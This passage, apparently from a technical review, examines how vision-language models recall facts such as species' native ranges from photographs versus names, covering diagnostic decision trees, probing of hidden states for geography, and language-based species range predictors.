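With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the system scored 78.4 F1, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. In tests with smaller models, replacing the trained language model with a randomly initialised one lowered the score to near chance. The knowledge that a koala is an animal therefore came from text, and the model could apply it to pictures without having seen an example.

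But the model wasn't simply identifying a crow and then looking up that crows are birds. When the researchers trained the adapter on scrambled labels, pairing "crow" with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus, the 8-billion-parameter system's score fell to 50.0. When they swapped labels only within a category, such as "crow" for penguins, the score stayed at 79.8. Among the broader categories, the system did better on those whose members looked alike. How well the language model knew the category in text had no detectable effect.

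Xu and colleagues conclude that the transfer depends on a category's members having something visual in common. Birds do, but animals native to Asia include tigers, giant pandas and king cobras, which look nothing alike, and a leopard in Africa looks much like one in India. Knowledge about ranges might therefore transfer from text to pictures less easily than knowledge about categories. Researchers could test this with the same design by training an adapter on species names alone, then asking the model whether the animal in a new photograph is native to Asia.

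### Whether newer models still have the problem

Newer models still seem to lose a little accuracy when the subject is pictured rather than named. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from photographs, compared with 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. The differences are only about 10 and 15 questions. The results also include questions about subjects that the model couldn't identify, so they don't isolate recall the way PopVQA does.

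Timing can still differ when accuracy is similar. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement in text, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. Most of the models gave their stored answer more often when the question used a picture. The researchers argue that a model recognises a name early enough for the false statement to suppress recall in the MLPs, but recognises a picture too late. Copying visual states from the second half of the model into the first layer made the answers to picture questions much closer to the answers to name questions.

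Two of the models in that experiment were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Venhoff and colleagues had found to recognise pictures early. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Paraselli and colleagues also found that early MLPs at the visual tokens contributed strongly to the stored answers in these two models. Venhoff and colleagues' account predicts this. A picture may be clear enough in the early layers for a model to recall a fact about its subject, but not to connect it with the subject's name elsewhere in the text. The experiment also covered only facts that the models could already recall from pictures, so it doesn't show how often recall fails.

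Late recognition should be less of a problem for models that reason at length, since they usually write the subject's name before they answer. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 questions about pictured subjects. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had identified the wrong subject. Giving it the right name corrected 84.9% of those, or about 65% of all the errors. The main obstacle for these models is getting the name right. But Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, found that models such as Qwen3-VL-8B still gave some wrong answers about subjects they had recognised correctly, including species.

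The work on reasoning models also shows that recognising a subject can itself depend on stored knowledge. For example, a model that notices two keys in a painting can identify Saint Peter if it knows that keys are his traditional attribute. Min and colleagues took reasoning that had led to a wrong name and inserted a distinctive clue of this kind before the model's first guess. This raised the rate of correct identifications by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. They used only subjects that the model sometimes identified correctly, so it already had the necessary knowledge. A distinctive mark on a moth's wing might help in the same way, but the model would have to recall which species has the mark before it could recall where that species lives.

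## Telling failures of recognition from failures of knowledge

When a vision-language model gives the wrong native range for an animal in a photograph, it may have mistaken the species, or it may have recognised it and still failed to produce the range. Vo and colleagues showed a model a photograph of a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, and asked what area the insect was native to. The model answered "The East Coast of North America", yet it agreed that the picture showed a Pale Tussock Moth. In another of their examples, a model placed China's Mukden Palace in Beijing instead of Shenyang. Asked whether the picture showed Mukden Palace, the model replied that it was the Forbidden City, so the mistake began with the identification.

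Vo and colleagues turned these follow-up questions into a decision tree and applied it to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 4,863 questions from Cohen and colleagues' PopVQA and 2,116 questions about plants and animals from *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023). For these species, *Encyclopedic VQA* pairs photographs from iNaturalist with questions that the species' Wikipedia article answers.

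### The four tests

The tree starts with recognition. The researchers ask the model whether the insect in the image is a Pale Tussock Moth, then repeat the question with the names of three other insects chosen at random. The model passes only if it answers yes to the right name and no to the other three. A model that always answers yes fails, and one that picks yes or no at random each time passes one time in 16. If the model fails, the researchers label the example an "unknown entity".

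The degradation test creates failures that are known to come from the image. The researchers take a picture that the model recognised and degrade it in up to four steps, each with more blur, noise, compression and shrinking. After each step, they ask the model about the right name again. They label the first copy that the model no longer recognises a "visual-evidence failure". They keep only as many of these failures as there are unknown entities, so their number doesn't show how often poor photographs cause errors in practice.

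If the model recognises the original picture, the researchers ask it the factual question, such as where the insect is native to. They count a correct answer as a success, using a text model, Llama 3 8B, to compare the answer with the reference when simple matching isn't enough.

After a wrong answer, the researchers ask again with the insect's name in place of "this insect", leaving the picture in the prompt. If the model answers correctly, the example is an "unrecallable fact", because the model could produce the fact but didn't produce it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, the example is an "unknown fact". The moth example doesn't include this second test, so it could belong to either group.

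### What happened with the species questions

The table shows the range of results across the four models, leaving out the artificially degraded pictures.

| Outcome | Species | PopVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Success, best model | 20.8% | 34.9% |

For species, by far the most common outcome was that the model passed the recognition test but couldn't answer the question even when given the species' name. Judging by the figures, naming the species corrected 17 to 30% of the wrong answers that followed successful recognition, compared with 28 to 36% in PopVQA. If the labels are right, missing knowledge explains more of these models' errors about species than late recognition does.

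The results combine questions about geographic ranges with questions about other facts. One asks which part of the world the temple tree frog lives in (Taiwan), while others ask about the habitat of a West Indian mollusc (rocks very high in the intertidal zone) or the height of a sweet cherry tree (15 to 32 metres). A model could easily know the frog's country but not the tree's height, so the share of unknown facts may be lower for geographic ranges. In the text-only tests described earlier, Qwen3 8B answered most questions about animals' distributions correctly, although it had four options to choose from.

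Vo and colleagues' filtering of the questions also makes the models look less knowledgeable. They removed yes-or-no questions and questions containing "or". They then replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped the question if any of the four models still answered correctly. Together these filters removed 52% of the species questions, but only 23% of those from PopVQA.

The white canvas is useful because models can answer some questions without seeing the picture. Mensink and colleagues found that two older text models, PaLM 2 and GPT-3, answered 19.7% and 15.5% of their questions this way. Asked what "this reptile" eats, a model can answer "insects" and often be right. But the filter removes some facts that a model may have stored. If one of the four models correctly guesses "North America" without seeing the bird, the filter removes the question for all four, including any that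 had recognised the bird and recalled its range. The remaining questions are more likely to concern species with unusual ranges, so the success rates probably understate how often these models give a correct range in an ordinary description.

The moth question could pass the filter only if no model guessed the moth's true range from a blank image. A model might still guess North America, and the East Coast may be this model's usual answer for an insect. Asking it the same question with a blank image would show whether the picture of the moth affected its answer.

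Some reference answers may also be wrong. Mensink and colleagues had experts answer 100 questions from their dataset using the relevant Wikipedia pages, and the majority answer matched the reference for 86. If a reference is wrong, a model that recognises the species and knows the right answer will fail both versions of the question, and the example will count as an unknown fact. The white canvas rarely removes such questions, because a model is unlikely to guess a wrong reference. If 14% of the original 4,400 species questions had wrong references and all of them survived, they would make up 29% of the final set. The true share is probably lower, since some of the mismatches may be the experts' mistakes, but wrong references could still account for a good part of the unknown facts.

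### How much recognition a "yes" requires

The recognition test draws its wrong names from the same broad group as the correct one, so the alternatives to a moth might be a beetle, a grasshopper and a dragonfly. A model that can tell only that the picture shows a moth could reject all three. Every model passed on at least 73.6% of the species questions, but it may have done so in some cases without identifying the species.

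*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* used a stricter test, in which models chose from a list of 96 species. The models included a compressed version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that Vo and colleagues also tested. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on clear iNaturalist photographs and on images from camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the field. BioCLIP is a much smaller specialist model trained on biological images.

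| Model | Clear photographs | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% |
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% |

The two experiments used different species, and choosing from 96 names is harder than answering four yes-or-no questions. Some errors also have little to do with recognition. Qwen3-VL 2B, for instance, gave no answer to 48.7% of the multiple-choice questions about camera-trap images, and these counted as wrong. But the 8B model rarely failed to answer, and it still chose the wrong species for over 40% of the clear photographs.

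When the vision-language models got an animal's species wrong, they often still identified its order, a much broader group such as the rodents or the carnivores. Their accuracy was 37 to 44% for species and 77 to 80% for order. A model that recognises only the order would often pass a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers were chosen at random, but it wouldn't have enough information to recall the species' range.

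How much misidentifying an animal affects the range a model gives depends on the species. The models identified the mule deer only 3.1% of the time, usually confusing it with another deer of the same genus. Both live in North America, so a model could name the wrong deer and still give the right continent. The models identified the aardvark 17.1% of the time and otherwise named a variety of unrelated animals. Since the aardvark lives only in Africa, many of those mistakes would also put it on the wrong continent.

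The camera-trap results are a more realistic version of the degradation test. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for species, genus and family, which suggests that blur, poor light and partly hidden animals made the images harder to read in general. BioCLIP's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, about as much as the best vision-language model's. In field images like these, misidentification could cause a much larger share of wrong ranges than the 6.4 to 26.4% in Vo and colleagues' results.

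### One name for two moths

The moth example is further complicated because two species share the name "Pale Tussock Moth." BugGuide's *Species Halysidota tessellaris* gives it as another name for the banded tussock moth, which lives in the eastern three-quarters of North America. The Missouri Department of Conservation's *Banded Tussock Moth* also lists this name. The moth in the photograph is the European and Asian species, *Calliteara pudibunda*.

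The model may have mistaken the European moth in the photograph for the American one, which would explain why it said yes to "Pale Tussock Moth" and placed the insect in eastern North America. The error would then be a failure of recognition that the recognition test didn't detect. Alternatively, the model may have recognised the European moth but recalled the American moth's range because the two share a name.

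A model that answered "North America" to the question "Where is the Pale Tussock Moth native to?" would receive the label "unknown fact", even if it could state the range of *Calliteara pudibunda* correctly. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, the researchers could ask whether the photograph shows *Calliteara pudibunda* or *Halysidota tessellaris*, then ask for the range of each by its scientific name. If the model chose the American species but gave both ranges correctly, it would have failed to recognize the moth. If it chose the European species but gave its range only when the question included the scientific name, it would have failed to recall the fact from the picture.

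Even this wouldn't work for every species. According to the Missouri Department of Conservation, adult banded tussock moths look basically identical to sycamore tussock moths, and specialists tell them apart by dissection. No model could reliably distinguish the two from a photograph of an adult, so a correct name would have to come from a guess or from other clues in the scene.

### What naming the species can show

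Naming the species in the question identifies it for the model and also makes the fact easier to recall. Suppose a model answers yes to "Pale Tussock Moth" because the picture shows a pale moth, but would have given a different name if asked to identify it. If it gives the right range once the question includes the name, Vo and colleagues' tree labels the fact unrecallable, which wrongly implies that the model had recognised the moth from the picture. Some of the facts labelled unrecallable (13.0 to 21.3%) are therefore probably misidentifications. Cohen and colleagues reduced this problem in PopVQA by requiring each model to produce the subject's name itself.

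As with the Andean flamingo, a name in the species set such as "West Indian Fuzzy Chiton" can also give away the answer.

A wrong answer after naming is equally hard to interpret. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and distinguished the facts a model had encoded from those it could recall. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't state directly. The gains were largest in difficult cases such as obscure facts, which would include the ranges of many species. Some of the facts that Vo and colleagues labelled unknown may therefore be in the models' weights. They note that their labels describe how a model behaved in the tests and don't prove that a fact is absent.

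Results from older models suggest that having the subject's name is often not enough to answer a question about it. When Mensink and colleagues added the name to the question, PaLM 2's accuracy rose from 19.7% to 31.0%. Adding the whole Wikipedia article raised it to 78.4%, so most of the questions were answerable, but PaLM 2 couldn't produce many of the answers from its own knowledge. The questions covered both landmarks and species, and current models have much more knowledge than PaLM 2.

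Hidden states might help distinguish the two kinds of failure. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) compared the states a model produced from a picture alone with those it produced when it also had the subject's name. By the final layers, the two sets of states were much more similar when the model had linked the picture to its stored knowledge than when it had not. In the failed cases, the states may have lacked the information needed to trigger recall. But when a model succeeds, it is about to give the same correct answer in both runs, which would make its final states similar anyway. A difference in earlier layers, before the answer forms, would be better evidence about the cause.

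### Predicting the kind of failure before the answer

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict the outcome of each test from hidden states, before the model had written any of its answer. They scored the probes with PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it for recognition, one ranks all the examples by how strongly the probe predicts that the model recognises the subject. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of examples so far that the model really did recognise, and recall is the share of all recognised examples found so far. The area is approximately the average precision at each recognised example:

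$$\text{PR-AUC} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P_k,$$

where $n$ is the number of recognised examples and $P_k$ is the precision on reaching the $k$-th of them. If a probe ranks four pictures and the model recognises the ones in first and third place, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking of a large set scores about the share of examples that belong to the target class, so the same score can be good for a rare outcome and poor for a common one.

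The table gives the best average score for each decision, multiplied by 100, along with the published score for random ranking.

| Decision | Best probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unrecallable or unknown fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probes for recognition and degraded images worked best with the hidden states at the last visual token. The other two probes worked best with those at the last eight tokens of the prompt, where the model has combined the image with the question.

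On these figures, the hidden states contain useful information about recognition but almost none about whether naming the subject would help. However, two of the random scores appear to have been swapped. The comparison of degraded images with unknown entities used equal numbers of each, so a random ranking should score about 50, not 31.4. Unrecallable facts made up 17 to 36% of the examples in the last comparison, so its random score should be in that range, not 49.8.

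Another result supports this interpretation. A probe that read only the last visual token scored 33.2 on the last decision. With two equal classes, the lowest possible score is about 31, so 33.2 would mean that the probe had ranked the examples almost exactly backwards. More plausibly, the random score was 31.4 and this probe had learned very little. The best probe's 53.5 would then be a clear but far from reliable sign that the model's hidden states differ between facts it can recall when given a name and facts it can't.

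The recognition score may be inflated because half of the unrecognised examples are artificially degraded copies, so a probe could do well partly by detecting blur and noise. The score of 97.0 for degraded images shows how easy they are to detect. A score on undamaged pictures alone would better show whether a probe can detect from the hidden states that a model has failed to recognise a species.

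When the probes were trained on PopVQA and tested on species, the average recognition score fell to 74.7, and the highest for any model was 78.6. For the model that failed to recognise only 6.4% of the species examples, even a random ranking would probably score above 80. Training a probe on celebrities and landmarks may therefore be of little use for species. The score for unrecallable facts fell only slightly, to 50.8. This is no better than chance according to the published random score, but well above chance if the scores were swapped.

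Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose what help to give each model. GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the species, added the predicted name to the question or supplied relevant facts. Accuracy on the species set, including degraded pictures, rose from 4.8–12.1% to 39.6–46.6%. In most cases, the largest share of the gain came from examples where GPT-5 supplied facts. The study compared these results only with giving no help, so supplying relevant facts for every question might have worked as well without any diagnosis. A fairer test of the probes would compare their choices with a random assignment of the same four kinds of help.

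## Reading coordinates and ranges from the names of places and species

The probes in the last section predicted whether a model would get a fact right. Researchers can also use a probe to try to read the fact itself, such as a city's latitude, from the hidden state at the city's name. Most of this work concerns places because, unlike a species' range, a place has coordinates.

### A map from place names

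Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through three Llama 2 models. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each name after every layer and trained a separate linear probe for each layer, using ridge regression:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

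Each row of $A$ is the hidden state for one place, the matching row of $Y$ is that place's latitude and longitude, and $W$ holds the probe's weights. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could overfit the training places.

The researchers scored the probes on new places with $R^2$, which compares the probe's errors with those from guessing the average every time:

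$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

Suppose three places have latitudes of 10, 30 and 50 degrees, and a probe predicts 14, 30 and 44. Its squared errors add up to 52. Guessing the average, 30, for all three would give 800, so $R^2$ is 1 − 52/800, or 0.935. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means it does worse.

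The table shows the scores 60% of the way through each model, including those for two sets of more local places.

| Places | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

The linear probe's accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which fits the earlier evidence that a model adds information to the hidden state at the end of a name. A nonlinear probe was little more accurate. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name also made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. If species work the same way, the model might retrieve a tiger's range when it reaches the word "tiger" in a caption, before it writes "native to".

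Researchers can also ask a model for coordinates directly. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, did this for 3,527 cities. With one prompt, the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA was off by 864 km on average and gave usable coordinates for 89% of the cities. With another, the average error fell to 386 km, but the model gave coordinates for only 31%. A probe makes a prediction for every name, so its average error doesn't leave out any cities.

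### How much comes from knowing the country

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce a good map even if the model did not represent coordinates. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn from the training examples where Japan is and put every Japanese place there, so the geography would come from the probe.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This share would be 0.5 by chance. In the 7B model, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned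 some geography, since features for larger regions could produce the same result.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment and measured how much of the variation in location is explained by country alone. Placing every location at the average position of its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama 2 probe. Within countries, the 7B model's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, $R^2$ was negative for every model tested.

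The model also holds some information about where places are within a country. Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model could predict from the country, which reduced the original probe's $R^2$ to almost zero. But a new probe trained on what remained ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably fit mostly the differences between countries, because they are much larger than the differences within them. A probe for species ranges could likewise score well by predicting the right continent while missing weaker information about where on the continent the species lives.

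### What word associations can do

Barenholtz also trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors. These give each word one list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, which stays the same in every context. GloVe has a vector for each word, so Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Wikipedia2Vec also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, which distinguishes places that share a name. The table compares both sets of vectors with two language models on the same places.

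| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same $R^2$, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. Because $R^2$ depends on squared errors, a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many accurate ones. Even for Llama 2, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9, half the predictions are off by more than 750 km, which is too inaccurate to draw the edge of most species' ranges.

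The static vectors work because texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary. Vectors for places farther east were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while vectors for places farther west were closer to those for the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: if a continuous property such as location affects how often words occur together, a linear probe can recover it from the resulting vectors.

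Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered a rough map without training a probe. They took the vectors that a Google text-embedding model outputs for place names, chose pairs of places at opposite extremes, and added up the differences:

$$d=\sum_k (p_k-q_k).$$

They then scored every other place by the cosine similarity between its vector and $d$. With two pairs of places, the scores correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Two pairs contain too little information to locate each country, so the layout must come mostly from the vectors. This helps answer Gurnee and Tegmark's worry that the probe supplies the geography, but shared vocabulary could still explain the layout.

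A model may only need to associate a city with the right country to answer a question about it. Such associations are less reliable for species, because people often write about animals outside their native range. Cane toads are native to Central and South America, but much of the writing about them concerns Australia, where people introduced them. A probe that relied on associations might place cane toads in Australia, so introduced species would be a good test of whether a probe has found the native range.

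### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a model may not use the direction a probe finds. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested this in GPT-Neo, a text model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict coordinates from the hidden states for city names, then edited the state $h$ at the end of a name in layer 12:

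$$h_{t+1}=h_t-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t},$$

where $L$ is the probe's error. Each step moves the state towards one that the probe would map to the city's true location. Reversing the sign moves it away. After 80 steps, the model continued from the edited state and completed a sentence saying which country the city is in.

Moving the state towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already making nearly full use of the location, so sharpening it could add little. But 80 steps in the wrong direction may also have produced a state unlike any that later layers normally receive, which could ruin any answer. They did not compare these changes with random ones of the same size or check other facts about the city.

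Another of their tests is more convincing because the edit had a specific target. They moved Tokyo's hidden state towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and trained a classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the top answer. The direction the probe found therefore affects later layers, but the classifier also uses other information to identify Tokyo's country.

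Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights lined up with their probe. They set one of these neurons in Llama 2 7B to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where this most hurt the model's prediction of the next word. That word was "Europe" in five of them, including one about Tenerife's many endemic species. The neuron clearly matters for some statements about Europe, but these extreme cases don't show how much it contributes in general.

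### Newer models and finer geography

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates remembering facts about particular places from working out what lies between them. Chu, Wang and colleagues trained three models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings. They then tested each model at locations from its training data and in parts of the city withheld from training.

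The format of the location made a small difference. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received Los Angeles coordinates as text, its descriptions scored 0.558 for similarity to the real ones at training locations and 0.533 in the withheld areas. With a continuous encoding, which gives nearby locations similar vectors, the scores were 0.556 and 0.552. Copying descriptions from the nearest training locations scored 0.521 in the withheld areas. For the other two models, the continuous encoding scored less than 0.01 higher than text in the withheld areas.

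Before this training, two of the three models wrote descriptions that scored lower than a listing description picked at random from the training data. These models may have had little information about the neighbourhoods, but the random description was also already in the right style. Probes recovered coordinates more accurately after training, so the training added geographic structure to the hidden states. This improvement is little evidence of how much the models had learned from ordinary text.

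Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, studied relations between places instead of coordinates. They used questions about British electoral wards, such as whether one ward is north of another, close to it or next to it. A probe of the final hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B identified which of seven types of question the model was processing with 99.95% accuracy, or 75.7% when the questions came from another region.

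Yet the model answered only 55% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and it got both a question and its opposite right 25.7% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50% and 25%. The wording of a question mostly reveals its type, so the probe could succeed even if the model held no information about where either ward was. The model did better on multiple-choice questions, choosing correctly from three options 71.7% of the time, which suggests that it held more information than its yes-or-no answers showed.

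The model and the benchmark disagreed partly because they had different cutoffs for "close". The benchmark counted two wards as close if they were within 47.76 km of each other, but the model's answers changed from "close" to "far" at about 17 km. Questions about whether a species lives "near" a place would have the same problem.

### Predicting an area

A coordinate probe gives one point, which is a poor description of a range. A point halfway between the lions of Tanzania and those of India lies in the sea off Somalia. Range predictors instead estimate the probability that a species occurs at each location:

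$$P(\text{present}\mid x,s)=\sigma\big(f(x)\cdot g(s)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is a vector for location $x$ and $g(s)$ is a vector for species $s$. The model multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a species has the vector (1, 3), a site in Borneo has (1, 1) and a site in the Congo has (1, −1). The sums are 4 for Borneo and −2 for the Congo, which give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12. Repeating this for every location produces a map of the species' predicted range.

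Hamilton, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Observational Data and Language for Species Range Estimation*, derive the species vector from text. A frozen language model, GritLM, turns a passage into a vector $e$, and a small trained network converts $e$ into $g(s)$. If that network were a single matrix $W$, the score would be

$$f(x)\cdot We=(W^\top f(x))\cdot e,$$

which is a linear probe on the language model's vector, with a different set of weights for each location. Their network has three layers, so it is more flexible than this, but the comparison shows how a range predictor extends a coordinate probe.

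The system's training data were iNaturalist sightings of 44,181 species and sections of Wikipedia articles. The sightings show only where people found each species, so the training treats all other species at the same spot, and all species at random locations, as absent. The system was tested on species whose sightings had been left out of training.

### A name or a description

The text can reveal a lot about where a species lives or very little. In *LD-SDM*, Sastry, Xing and colleagues (2023) gave a frozen Llama 2 model only the names of a bird's class, order, family, genus and species. A trained network then combined the model's output with information about each location, using attention instead of the simple product above. Hamilton and colleagues used Wikipedia summaries that described either a species' habitat or its range, and also tried classification names in their own system.

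The table shows their results for unseen species. For each species, they ranked locations by predicted probability and calculated average precision against an expert map, where 1 is a perfect score. The IUCN set has 2,418 species, and the eBird set has 535 birds, many of them North American. All results except those in the first row also use environmental data.

| What the predictor has for each species | IUCN | eBird |
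|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one average map for all species | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Genus-level classification | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Species-level classification | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Habitat description | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Range description | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Sightings of the species itself, in training | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The range descriptions work best because they usually name countries or regions. The one for the yellow baboon says it lives from Kenya and Tanzania to Zimbabwe and Botswana. Turning this sentence into a map requires knowing where those countries are, but the text already supplies the range. Habitat descriptions can also contain clues to location. The one for the hyacinth macaw mentions the caatinga, a type of dry forest in Brazil.

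The classification names are a better test of what the language model contributes from its own weights, and the results are weak. Adding the species to the genus raised the score by only 0.02 or 0.03. On the eBird set, the names did slightly worse than using the same average map for every species, although that map had an advantage because it included sightings of the test species. If the language model's vectors contained each species' range in a form the predictor could use, adding the species name should have helped much more.

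This doesn't prove that language models lack the information. GritLM is trained to represent whole passages, and a scientific name alone may not elicit much of what it has learned about the species.

Sastry and colleagues got more encouraging results with larger models, but the results are hard to interpret. They tested 84 rare birds that were absent from training. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, their system scored 59.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes mistakes less when they are near a true location, compared with 73.9 for birds it had trained on. They don't give a score for a simple baseline on the unseen birds, so it isn't clear how much of the 59.3 requires a language model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.3 and the 13-billion-parameter version 55.7, so scores did not improve steadily with size.

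The system also predicted the unseen birds in many places with no records of them. Sastry and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on broader taxonomic groups. Some of those places may be part of the birds' true ranges, since rare birds have few records. But the explanation fits Hamilton and colleagues' study, where results differed little between genus and species names.

### Ruling out what relatives reveal

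A predictor trained on sightings of other species can map a species it hasn't seen, even if the language model never stored that species' range. If most of a genus lives in the Andes, the predictor can place a new member there too. The language model only needs to supply the fact that the species are related, which is in the name.

Leaving out individual species therefore isn't enough. A stricter experiment would leave out whole genera or families, much as Gurnee and Tegmark left out countries. It should also compare the predictor with a baseline that uses taxonomy but no language model, such as the average map of the other species in the genus.

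Random embeddings would provide another control. Giving each species an unrelated random vector would show how much a flexible predictor can memorise about the species in its training data, but the predictor should do no better than an average map for an unseen species. A more useful version would give each genus, family and order its own random vector and represent each species by the sum of its groups' vectors. Related species would still have similar vectors, but those vectors would contain nothing a language model had learned from text, so any advantage over this control would have to come from the language model. Neither LD-SDM nor Hamilton and colleagues' main comparisons include this taxonomic control.

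Some scientific names indicate a species' range, as the common name "Andean flamingo" does. *Grus americana*, the whooping crane, lives in North America, and *Grus japonensis*, the red-crowned crane, lives in East Asia. Their common names don't indicate where they live. Because the two birds share a genus, a predictor given only their classification down to the genus would draw the same map for both.

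No known study has trained a probe on the hidden states at species' names and tested it against range maps. LD-SDM comes closest, since its language model is frozen and receives only names. A direct test could run common names through a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, save the hidden state at the end of each name, and train a linear probe for each cell of a world grid. The score should include how well the probe separates species within a genus, as Barenholtz measured for places within a country. If the probe put the whooping crane and the red-crowned crane on the right continents without having trained on any cranes, their relatives' ranges could not explain the result. Repeating the test with static word vectors for the same species would show whether ordinary word associations could do as well.

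## Reading location from the representation of an image

A probe can also predict coordinates from a model's representation of a photograph. Its target is then where the camera was, rather than the location of a named place. For a photograph of the tiger in the Berlin zoo, a perfect probe would output Berlin's coordinates. Probes on photographs therefore measure how much a model represents about where the photograph was taken. The animal's native range may contribute to the prediction, but most existing results can't show how much.

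### What a probe recovers from a photograph

Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, probed 18 models. Eight were vision-only models, which learn from pictures without captions. The other ten, which also learned from text, were three CLIP-type encoders and seven versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3.

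The researchers sorted 4.2 million geotagged Flickr photographs by visual content into 40 clusters, such as streets, food and animals, and added a separate set of landmarks. To reduce the bias towards rich countries, they divided the world into cells along administrative boundaries and drew 5,000 photographs per cluster, with at most five from any cell. The sample was still uneven. The G7 countries' share fell from 57% to 44%, while Africa's rose from 1.6% to only 3.7%.

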